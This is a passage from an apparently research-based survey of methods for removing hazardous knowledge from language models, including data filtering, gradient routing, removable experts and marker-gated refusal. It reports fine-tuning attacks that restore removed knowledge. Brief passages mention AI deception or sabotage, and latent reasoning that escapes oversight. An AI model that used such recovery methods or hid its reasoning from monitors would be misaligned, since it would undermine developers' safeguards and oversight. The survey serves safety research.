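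The team reports this as a 33% reduction. At the threshold they chose, they found no significant loss in prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisy, though, rising at some thresholds and falling at others.

The experiment is weaker evidence than *Deep Ignorance*. The unfiltered model scored barely above chance, so there was little hazardous knowledge for the filter to prevent, and filtering removed only a third of that margin. Chen and colleagues call the model medium-sized without giving a parameter count, and they leave fine-tuning attacks to future work. Their result does support the claim that a developer can remove some weapons-related text without obvious damage to other abilities.

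### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both of these filters keep or remove whole documents. But a news story about a war may contain two sentences on a disease, and a long medical page may contain paragraphs of ordinary history. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore tried removing individual tokens. OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 model had learned some French from phrases quoted in its English training documents, which suggested that small pieces of text matter.

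*Bergson* (2026), a paper on software for tracing what a model learned back to its training data, describes a later experiment with the strongly filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers fine-tuned the model on proxy biology, estimated how much each token contributed, removed the most influential 10% and trained the model again. Its loss, a measure of how badly it predicted the biosecurity test material, rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed 10% of the tokens at random. What a model learns about a hazardous subject may therefore depend on a small part of the text.

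Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Medicine isn't hazardous, but even small models learn enough of it for researchers to measure how much of it filtering removes. They trained models of between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Only about 23% of the pages contained no medical tokens. In whole documents that a classifier labelled medical, only about half of the tokens were medical.

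Labelling tokens is harder than labelling documents, because a word such as "virus" can be a medical term or a computing term. The researchers used a tool that breaks down a language model's activations into features that people can often interpret, and picked 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that showed some sign of medical content, so that the whole phrase "insert the catheter" counts as medical and not only its last word. They then used these labels to train a much smaller classifier, which needed little enough compute to run on all the training data.

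They then compared two ways of using the labels. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't see them. This leaves gaps in sentences, but it keeps the model from learning medicine as context for other text.

For any given drop in medical ability, filtering tokens harmed biology ability less than filtering documents did. The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams. The token-filtered ones did slightly worse on biology and not noticeably worse on other subjects. Another language model graded answers to common health questions and marked the token-filtered models' answers correct at most about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. This looks more like ignorance than like the gibberish that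 some unlearned models produce, although other answers repeated themselves endlessly.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the effect of a filter as compute slowdown. They take the filtered model's loss on medical text and ask how little compute would have brought an unfiltered model to the same level:

$$\text{compute slowdown}=\frac{\text{compute used to train the filtered model}}{\text{compute an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}$$

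Suppose unfiltered models reach a loss of 4.0 on medical text with 1 unit of compute, 3.5 with 10 units and 3.1 with 100 units. A developer trains a filtered model with 100 units, and its loss is 3.5. An unfiltered model needs 10 units to reach that loss, so the slowdown is 100 ÷ 10 = 10. With a better filter, the loss after 100 units might be 4.0, which an unfiltered model reaches with 1 unit, so the slowdown would be 100. A modest difference in loss becomes a large difference in slowdown because loss falls slowly as compute grows.

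For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filtering had larger effects on larger models. This is encouraging, because one might expect larger models to learn more from whatever a filter misses.

The figure of 7,000 is less reliable than the figure of 30. Rathi and Radford increased the training data in step with model size, so their largest model used roughly 900 times as much compute as their smallest. A slowdown of 7,000 therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the main series, so the estimate appears to depend on extending the trend beyond the measured range. The figure also doesn't mean that an attacker needs 7,000 times as much compute, because the attacker starts with a finished model that has already learned English and a good deal of biology, and only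 has to add the missing knowledge.

Filtering also has to begin early. When the researchers trained on unfiltered text for the first 40% of the run, the filter was about ten times less effective. They suggest that a developer could release the filtered model to the public and train a second version on the removed text for approved users, without repeating the whole pretraining run. They expect this extra training to be expensive for an attacker.

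### Filtering and unlearning under the same attack

Rathi and Radford also compared filtering with the unlearning method RMU. They attacked each model by fine-tuning it on medical papers from PubMed until it predicted such papers as well as the unfiltered model did. At 1.8 billion parameters, the attack took 1.5 times as many tokens with document filtering as with RMU, 3 times as many with loss masking, and 13 times as many with token removal. RMU had looked the most effective before the attack, with a loss three times as high as that of token removal, but most of this effect disappeared within a few steps of fine-tuning.

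Undoing a defence by fine-tuning took a smaller share of pretraining compute in larger models, whichever defence they had. The share fell faster for RMU than for filtering, so filtering's advantage over RMU grew with model size.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) also used medicine as its test topic and trained models of up to about a billion parameters. It removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of all tokens, and tested whether a model would resist better if training also worked against medicine directly. Ordinary training continues on the filtered text, but every 50 steps the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The same crude operation can wreck a finished model when used for unlearning. Here it did limited damage, perhaps because ordinary training continued to maintain the model's other abilities.

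The table gives the number of PubMed tokens each model needed to match its unfiltered counterpart. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model, so that column shows the combined effect of filtering and unlearning.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering and RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 160,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 |
| 224 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 |
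| 521 million | 120,000 | 180,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 |
| 1,030 million | 100,000 | 230,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the largest size, DETER increased the number of tokens the attack needed 20-fold. It also increased the model's loss on biology questions by less than token filtering or RMU did. But every model caught up with its unfiltered counterpart, and did so on very little data. A hundred thousand tokens is about the length of a novel, and even two million is only 0.01% of the largest model's pretraining tokens. The totals in the document filtering column also don't rise with model size, so a filter can hold a larger model back by a greater factor during pretraining without making the finished model any harder to retrain.

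These numbers seem to contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models withstood 300 million tokens, but the two experiments measured different things. O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to specific questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers in general, which depends a lot on vocabulary and phrasing. A model can learn the style of medical papers, but not most of medicine, from a novel's worth of text. The document filters may also have left a good deal of medicine in the training data, as Rathi and Radford found when they counted tokens.

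The smaller figures are therefore weak evidence that filtered knowledge comes back easily. They do show that a filter's durability depends heavily on the test, so filtering isn't always "ten times as durable as unlearning". The *Deep Ignorance* measure seems more relevant to hazardous knowledge, because someone misusing a model needs particular facts more than fluent medical prose.

### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

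A model might be unable to learn to refuse questions about a subject missing from its training data. The studies that filtered out toxic text gave some support to this idea. Rathi and Radford tested it by training their largest models to refuse health questions and answer all others.

The model trained with medical tokens removed refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse ordinary questions noticeably more often. The model trained with loss masking did slightly worse than the unfiltered one. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary questions nearly as often as medical ones.

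Rathi and Radford suspect that token removal makes the task easier because the model only has to distinguish words it has learned from words it hasn't. Toxicity is different, since a toxic sentence may consist entirely of familiar words. Their explanation also implies that a model will have trouble telling filtered subjects apart, and they confirmed this on small models, which could distinguish medicine from other subjects but had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A hospital that filtered out two hazardous subjects might therefore be unable to train its assistant to refuse one and discuss the other with approved staff.

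### Model size and real hazards

The largest twins with a published size have 6.9 billion parameters, and leading commercial models are much larger. The trend with size so far favours filtering. Besides the medical results, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that removing viral proteins had a greater effect on larger models. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few documents that slip through the filter or from a few examples in a prompt. They call for experiments on models of more than 7 billion parameters, but no twin experiment of that size appears to have been published.

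Experiments on filtering medical text may also be a poor guide to filtering weapons knowledge. Medicine comes up in so many kinds of everyday text that no filter can find all of it, but missing one page makes little difference. A particular hazardous method may appear in only a handful of documents, which could make it easier to remove completely or could make the filter fail if it misses a single document. None of the medical experiments can show which is true, and *Deep Ignorance* comes closer only because its questions cover narrower facts.

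The tests also fall well short of measuring harm. O'Brien and colleagues note that their tests cover factual knowledge but not image understanding or tool use, which a real project might require. No published study seems to have compared how far novices get on a task with a filtered model and with its unfiltered counterpart. Such a trial would show whether people can do less with a model that scores lower on exams, and researchers could run it safely by using a harmless laboratory procedure as a proxy.

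Misuse is also the only threat these experiments address. Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could deceive people or sabotage their work, and Rathi and Radford make a similar suggestion about descriptions of the methods used to test and monitor AI systems, but neither team tried it.

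## Experiments that train knowledge into removable parts

Finding all the hazardous text in billions of documents is difficult, and a model learns from whatever its filter misses. Knowledge localisation depends less on finding all of it. The developer trains the model on all the data, but steers what the model learns about the hazardous subject into designated parameters and deletes them afterwards. The method shapes pretraining, as filtering does, and then changes the trained model, as unlearning does.

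With this method, the hospital's developer could also get two assistants from one training run. Vetted staff would use the complete model, and everyone else would use the version without the designated parameters.

### How gradient routing works

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced the basic technique. Engineers call the prediction step of training the forward pass. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works back from the loss and calculates gradients, which determine how to change each parameter. Gradient routing leaves the forward pass alone but multiplies the gradients by weights that depend on the text. If L is the loss, v the output of one unit and u any unit that v feeds into, the routed gradient is

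$$\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial v}=\sum_{u}\alpha_{vu}\,\frac{\tilde\partial L}{\tilde\partial u}\,\frac{\partial u}{\partial v}$$

The developer chooses the weights α. If they are all 1, training proceeds as usual. Setting one to 0 blocks the learning signal along that connection. When training text is about viruses, the developer can block the signal to most units in a layer so that only a few designated units learn from it.

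To remove a subject, the team used a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. **Expand:** Add new units to some layers of an untrained network.
2. **Route:** Train the network on all the text. On selected words in forget-domain texts, reduce or even reverse learning in the original units of those layers, so that the new units do most of it.
3. **Ablate:** Delete the new units, then fine-tune briefly on other text to repair the damage.

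The first language test used a 28-million-parameter model and children's stories. The forget domain was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland, about a fifth of the data. When the team labelled every such story, filtering resisted retraining best. When some labels were missing, gradient routing removed more of the target knowledge than filtering, both before and after retraining on 64 of the forgotten stories. It also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text routed.

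In a larger test on a 700-million-parameter model, the team routed only 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units initially hurt the model's performance more on general web text than on virology. The team then repaired the model with 32 steps of training on general text and retrained it on two virology examples. Its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on virology, compared with 0.03 on general text. The virology figure hardly changed when the team excluded the 20 routed terms, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those terms. But retraining on two examples is a very light test of recovery compared with the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used.

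### Selective Gradient Masking

In the original technique, blocking the signal at a unit's output also disturbs learning in everything that comes before that unit. Some parameters that survive the deletion still learn from the hazardous text, too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, addressed both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It calculates every gradient in the normal way, then sets the gradients of the ordinary parameters to zero before they can change. The treatment of each text depends on its label:

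| Label | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Forget domain | Normal | Designated ones only |
| Retain domain | Designated parameters switched off | Ordinary ones only |
| No label | Normal | All |

Switching off the designated parameters while training on retain text teaches the model to work without them. In each layer, these parameters belong to one of the 32 attention heads, which combine information from different words, and to 64 of the few thousand other units.

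The first experiment removed Spanish from a model of 64 million parameters trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The team withheld the labels from some of the Spanish stories to imitate a poor classifier. With a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, the model read 144 million Spanish tokens without any masking. After deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% as many. This leakage was smaller in larger models, although even the largest model tested was tiny. The method also made the model's English slightly worse. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, its English was about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data and stopped 80% of the way through training.

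The second experiment removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. An existing classifier supplied the topic labels, so they included any mistakes it made. The team compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They report Rathi and Radford's compute slowdown as a percentage, called the compute penalty. A 20-fold slowdown is a 95% penalty, and a 100-fold slowdown is a 99% penalty.

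| Compute penalty | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

The goal is a high penalty on biology and a low one on everything else. The filters improved general knowledge because the team replaced the removed articles with more text on other subjects. SGTM had a general-knowledge penalty of about 6% because its training included text from which most of the model learns nothing.

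At the same level of related knowledge, the SGTM model was worse at biology than the filtered models, which Shilov and colleagues regard as the better trade-off. A hospital might still prefer the weak filter because it removed nearly as much knowledge of biology and far less of medicine and chemistry.

The recovery test retrained each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. The model treated with RMU, the unlearning method, needed 13 million biology tokens to recover. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million. The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens, so undoing SGTM took about two-thirds as much biology text as the original training.

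SGTM might have resisted retraining only because its general knowledge was slightly worse. To check this, the team repeated the test on filtered models taken from earlier in training, when their general knowledge was as weak as SGTM's. In this comparison, SGTM resisted retraining for about as long as the weak filter. Its biology knowledge also came back faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had removed some of it only superficially. SGTM therefore seems about as durable as filtering. The models were too small to answer questions about hazardous biology, so all of this evidence comes from how well they predict text.

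### Separate modules for four domains

A developer might want to withhold several subjects from different groups of users. With filtering, each combination requires its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tried to produce all the combinations at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. Each layer has a large core and several small modules, one for each restricted subject. The layer's output is

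$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where h_in is the input, E₁ is the core, the other E's are modules, and each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. Virology text turns on the virology module and always updates it. In the main experiment, such text also updates the core half the time, so the separation is deliberately incomplete. In a test on children's stories, raising this share from none to all improved the core from 0.90 to 0.97 of normal performance, but also raised performance on the topics meant to be missing from 0.69 to 0.89.

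These figures are compute ratios, which equal one minus the compute penalty. A model trained without any text on a subject still scores well above zero, because much of predicting a text depends on general English. Filtered models scored 0.78 on story topics missing from their training data, and GRAM scored 0.77 with the relevant modules off. In one test, GRAM continued a story about a boy who hears a strange whirring outside, and it wrote about a small glowing alien with its alien module on and about tiny robots working in the fields with the module off.

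The main experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four restricted domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each domain supplied about 40 million tokens, against 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM nearly matched filtering on general text and on domains left on or turned off, with one training run instead of five. Retraining reversed most of the effect of an unlearning method based on entropy maximisation, but GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did. The retraining used only about half a million tokens per domain, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with much more data to recover some of the knowledge from any of these models.

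The team then trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size. Larger models with a subject removed fell further behind ordinary models on that subject but stayed close on the rest. The team did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM also learned virology better than expected from the trend, which the researchers attribute to a change in how they combined gradients.

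A simpler method did about as well as GRAM when the labels were complete. The researchers trained a model on general text alone, froze it, and then trained a small add-on called a LoRA adapter for each domain. When several parts were on at once, virology performance stayed the same in GRAM but fell with the adapters. This matters to a developer with many kinds of users, because four modules can be combined in 16 ways. The researchers don't have a clear explanation for the difference.

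### Missing labels and absorption

GRAM had its clearest advantage over filtering when the team trained 400-million-parameter models with half of the labels withheld. Filtering and the adapters treated unlabelled text as general text, so the models learned the restricted subjects from it. GRAM turned on every module for unlabelled text and updated all the parameters. After the team removed the modules, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted subjects, compared with 0.85 for both alternatives. Its general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99. The team had to resize the core and modules to get good results in this test, so the design wasn't exactly the same.

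Cloud and colleagues had proposed that this kind of result comes from an effect they call absorption. Training on labelled text first creates useful features in the designated parameters. Those features then help the model predict similar unlabelled text. Because the model now makes smaller errors on this text, training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

Cloud and colleagues illustrated the idea in an early experiment that routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activations. After training, that dimension was also associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had never routed. They saw no benefit from unlabelled text in an older modular design that uses only one module at a time. This fits the explanation, since a module's features can't reduce errors on a text when the module is off.

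Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption more directly by measuring how strongly unlabelled text would change each part of their bilingual model. Spanish text changed the designated parameters much more than English text did, as absorption predicts. But in the ordinary parameters the difference was small, so Spanish still seemed to be changing them. They suspect that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. They also took the measurements on a model trained with perfect labels, so the results don't show absorption developing while labels are missing. Roland and colleagues still treat absorption as a hypothesis.

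Only the Wikipedia experiment had realistic labelling mistakes. In the Spanish and GRAM tests, the researchers withheld labels artificially, so the unlabelled texts were probably much like the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual documents, and a module trained on typical virology papers may absorb less from those.

### Moving existing knowledge into removable experts

All of these methods have to start before pretraining, so they can't help a developer who already has a model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) describes REX, a method for moving knowledge that a model has already learned. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

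REX finds the eight experts in each layer that hazardous text activates most compared with general text. It copies them as new experts and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the new experts and the router, while general text updates only the original experts and the router and can't be routed to the new ones. Extra training objectives encourage the router to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer then deletes the new experts and uses RMU to suppress the hazardous knowledge that remains.

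The team tested REX by fine-tuning three open models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed. The table gives scores on the biology part of WMDP.

| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Deleted, then RMU | Fine-tuned after deletion and RMU | Fine-tuned before final deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% | 32.4% | 63.0% | 42.8% |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% | 29.6% | 64.6% | 55.0% |
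| Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% | 33.6% | 55.7% | 41.3% |

The new experts seem to hold hazardous knowledge. When the team put them back into the cleaned Qwen3.5 model, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%. In Intern-S2, deleting the same number of other, randomly chosen experts barely changed the score.

But deletion alone left most of the knowledge in place, and RMU accounts for much of the low score. Jin and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the developer reattaches the experts, fine-tunes the whole model and deletes them just before release. That is useful for a developer's own training, but a member of the public who downloads the model can only fine-tune it after the deletion. The second-to-last column is the closest test of that. For Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, fine-tuning returned the score almost exactly to its level before RMU. It seems to have undone RMU's suppression and left only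 the effect of deleting the experts, about 20 points. A matched RMU model without REX returned to 78.8% on Qwen3.5, so REX is still an improvement. An attacker would also train on hazardous text, which is a harder test than fine-tuning on ordinary instructions.

REX lowered Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, and most of the loss was in biology and health subjects. RMU alone left these subjects largely intact. REX would therefore give the hospital more durable removal, but the model would lose some of the knowledge that staff need.

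### Keeping the knowledge and restricting access

*Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, July 2026) takes the opposite approach. Its method, Token Inoculation, leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and trains the model to answer hazardous questions only when a special marker is present. Lee, Han and Yun first continue a model's pretraining on biology papers, placing the marker before each sentence that a scoring method rates as hazardous. They then fine-tune the model on hazardous questions both with the marker, followed by an answer, and without it, followed by a refusal. The company that runs the model controls the marker and leaves it out for ordinary users.

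Token Inoculation lowered a 14-billion-parameter model's WMDP biology score from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. Its average score on MMLU's biology, virology and non-science subjects fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training lowered the WMDP biology score further, to 1.9%, but the MMLU average fell to 47.9% because the model refused many harmless questions. It refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for Token Inoculation. Users who typed the marker into their questions got slightly more refusals.

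Lee and colleagues argue that a model needs to know the hazardous answers to refuse precisely. In 24 training runs, they varied the share of correct answers in the marked training examples. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing only the hazardous questions (correlation 0.54). This seems to conflict with Rathi and Radford's finding that token removal made refusal training easier, but their model had to separate a whole unfamiliar subject from everything else, while Lee and colleagues' models had to make a distinction within virology.

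Token Inoculation assumes that attackers never get the weights, so it doesn't protect an open model. The hospital could use it on its own servers, where ordinary staff would have access to more virology than if the whole subject were removed.

### Entangled subjects and trusted users

Spanish and Lisp, like Korean in the distillation experiments, are much easier to separate from other text than hazardous biology is from the biology a hospital needs. Cloud and colleagues hope that localisation can remove a narrower set of abilities than filtering, but they accept that removing one ability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues warn that clean separation may be impossible for some subjects. Their virology module covers virology papers in general, so turning it off removes knowledge relevant to vaccines as well as to weapons. None of the pretraining experiments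 tried to separate these two kinds of knowledge.

After pretraining, commercial models learn to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Roland and colleagues also don't know whether this training would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. The REX experiments give some evidence about instruction training, but they used a different method on models that had already finished pretraining.

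The main argument for localisation is therefore that it can give trusted users access to the restricted knowledge, which filtering can do only with more training. This helps them only if the complete model is good at the restricted subject. In the Wikipedia experiment, SGTM's standard settings gave biology an 85% compute penalty before any deletion, so trusted users would have gained little. With looser settings, the penalty was 30% before deletion and still 88% after it. GRAM came closer to normal performance with its modules on, but Roland and colleagues expect that using it in a commercial model would take significant engineering work. The developer would also have to keep the removable parts secure, because anyone who obtained the complete model would have the restricted knowledge without retraining.

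## Tests of inference from permitted knowledge

Suppose a developer wants a model that doesn't know Mount Fuji is a volcano, an example from *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025). The model might deduce the fact if it still knows that the mountain has a summit crater and that volcanic activity forms craters. It might generalise from thousands of travel reports that describe ash, hot springs and a cone-shaped peak without using the word "volcano". It might learn the fact from text the filter missed, such as a remark in a cookbook. Or a user might paste an encyclopedia entry into the prompt.

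These routes need different remedies. A better filter would catch the cookbook, but it can't stop a user from pasting text. Blocking the deduction means removing facts about craters that the developer may want to keep. Testers can also confuse the routes, because a model gives the same answer whether it worked it out or read it in a cookbook.

### Deduction from retained facts

In theory, deleting a fact achieves little if the remaining facts imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* with an invented family network. It contains 100 people, 400 family relationships, 48 rules, and 300 facts about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. One rule implies that if Camila's husband is Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, then Wyatt is Camila's child (the rules ignore stepchildren).

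The researchers fine-tuned four models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on all these facts. They then applied four unlearning methods to one relationship at a time, 55 in total. For each relationship, they worked out which sets of facts a model would have to lose, at a minimum, before nobody could derive the target from the rest. They scored each method on two measures:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{|U\cap U^*|}{|U^*|}\qquad\text{accuracy}=\frac{|(K\setminus U^*)\setminus U|}{|K\setminus U^*|}$$

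K is everything the model knew before unlearning, U is what it lost, and U* is whichever minimal set overlaps most with U. Recall is the share of the facts in U* that the model lost, and accuracy is the share of the other facts in K that it kept.

Gradient ascent, which trains a model to get worse at predicting the target, removed the target with little other damage. But no method scored 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. Gradient ascent came closest, with a recall of 0.75 on a 7-billion-parameter Llama model when accuracy had to stay at 0.8 or above. An accuracy of 0.8 still means losing about 140 of the 700 facts to hide one. On the larger models, when recall was at least 0.8, gradient ascent kept more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships, so the damage fell mostly on knowledge close to the target.

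This test puts the unlearning methods at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues gave them only the target fact, so they removed any supporting facts only by accident. A developer who knew the rules could have listed those facts too.

Wei and colleagues used real facts instead of invented families, with 200 facts for each of two models, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters. After unlearning, they asked each model about related facts and collected chains of up to three facts that led to the unlearned one. A stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated how surely the unlearned fact followed from those facts alone. Its ratings agreed well with those of three PhD students on a sample of 50 unlearned facts.

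In most cases, unlearning looked at least 20% less effective when related facts were taken into account. One model, for example, had apparently lost the fact that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But it retained two related facts, that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place. Together they make the firm an obvious guess for who designed the building, though they don't prove it.

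The percentages can be misleading when unlearning had barely worked. On a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (complete removal), one method's score fell from 0.027 to 0.007, a 74% drop that hardly matters. A more informative example is a method whose score fell from 0.690 to 0.585 while the model's answers about 94% of nearby facts stayed the same.

*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on models with 27 and 31 billion parameters, apparently the largest in a published test of this kind. The facts concern characters in the Harry Potter novels. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings may still know that both are children of Arthur and Molly. For each model, the researchers chose the 100 target facts with the most chains of supporting facts. They compared unlearning the target alone, the target with every supporting fact they had found,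 and the target with a "minimum cut", which contains at least one fact from every chain. In choosing the cut, they favored facts that the model holds less confidently, on the assumption that losing them does less harm.

The table shows results for negative preference optimisation combined with ordinary training on text to keep. A chain scores 1 if the model now gets any fact in it wrong. Otherwise, its score is the proportion of confidence the model has lost in the chain's weakest fact. The other columns give the share of nearby facts for which the model's answer didn't change.

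| Facts unlearned | Qwen3.5: chains broken | Qwen3.5: nearby facts | Gemma 4: chains broken | Gemma 4: nearby facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 0.555 | 0.948 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Target and all supporting facts | 0.947 | 0.613 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Target and minimum cut | 0.883 | 0.891 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

Unlearning every supporting fact broke nearly all the chains, but on Gemma it also destroyed most of the surrounding knowledge. With two cruder methods, Gemma's scores on nearby facts and on a general reasoning test fell to zero. The minimum cut is a better compromise.

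A fact can still be recovered if even one chain leading to it is intact. Qwen3.5 had about 32 chains per target, so an average score of 0.883 could leave three or four of them usable. The search for chains also missed some. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of targets from 100 to 200, the average score across five methods fell from 0.92 to 0.73, and a realistic list of hazardous facts would probably be much longer. These scores come from questioning the model, so they don't show whether further training would restore the supporting facts.

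### Deductions the model makes by itself

These tests show that a missing fact can be deduced from what a model retains, but a rule set or a second model makes the deduction. The model itself could know the premises and never combine them. In *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, Evans (2026) uses "out-of-context reasoning" to mean that a model reaches a conclusion through reasoning that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, a model asked who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born might immediately name Camilo José Cela. To do so, it has to combine her birth year, 1989, with the fact that Cela won that year.

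How well a model combines facts depends on how it learned them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), researchers taught a model the invented fact that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python. The model could often say who created Kevin's favourite language, which required combining the new fact with one from pretraining. When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, models failed unless they could write out their reasoning. They succeeded again when the two facts appeared together in a training document or in the prompt. Teaching a model one missing fact may therefore also let it draw conclusions that combine that fact with what it already knows.

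Newer models are much better at deducing answers without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt tested them on questions such as which element's atomic number equals Nikola Tesla's age at death (86, so radon). The models had to answer immediately, and always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

| Model | Two-step questions | Three-step questions |
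|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four-step questions. Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's hidden reasoning, and marked any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that unreported reasoning made Gemini's figures much too high. Gemini and Opus did better when the prompt included meaningless filler (the numbers from 1 to 300), which gave them more room to compute before answering. Filler raised Gemini's two-step score from 46% to 60%.

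Nobody had removed any of these facts, so the experiment doesn't measure leakage directly, but it shows that the ability that makes leakage possible has grown quickly. An assistant that is allowed to write out its reasoning doesn't need to deduce silently to follow a short chain like the one about Tesla. Silent deduction matters more for oversight, because a developer can read written reasoning and notice a model heading towards something it shouldn't know.

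### Hints scattered through the training data

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can piece together a fact that no single document states. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on documents that each gave the distance or direction between a known city and a place labelled, for example, "City 50337". Five labels stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos, and each had about 5,000 documents. To rule out easy answers, they used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the labelled city and added random errors to the distances.

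The researchers then asked the models what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. The models named the right city 56% of the time on average. They could also use the answer. When asked to choose a typical food of the city from a list where the other foods came from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57%.

The other tasks were more abstract. Models trained on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, could often state the rule that produced them, in this case dividing by three and rounding down. In another task, each document recorded individual flips of a biased coin. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time, with 90% confidence, takes at least 122 flips. The probabilities the models gave were enough to identify which coin 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models had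 trained on. The models must therefore have combined evidence from many documents.

When the team instead put up to 200 of the documents in a prompt, GPT-3.5 did worse than after fine-tuning and essentially failed on the city and coin tasks. A developer who checks for leakage by putting a sample of permitted documents in a prompt might therefore miss what a model can learn from the full collection.

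The models' performance was unreliable, however. They struggled with more complicated rules and did poorly when the documents mixed two rules without naming either. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, which would require much more complex reasoning.

Identifying the cities was also easier than inferring a hazardous fact that had been filtered out of the training data. Thousands of documents contained the relevant evidence and almost nothing else, whereas hints about a hazardous fact would be scattered among billions of unrelated pages. And the models had already learned about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there, so they only had to link it to a label. A model trained on filtered data would have to work out the missing fact.

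GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the team compared them, which suggests the ability grows with general capability. No published study appears to have repeated these experiments on a leading model of late 2026, or measured how many removed facts can still be inferred from a filtered pretraining dataset.

### Traces that a filter misses

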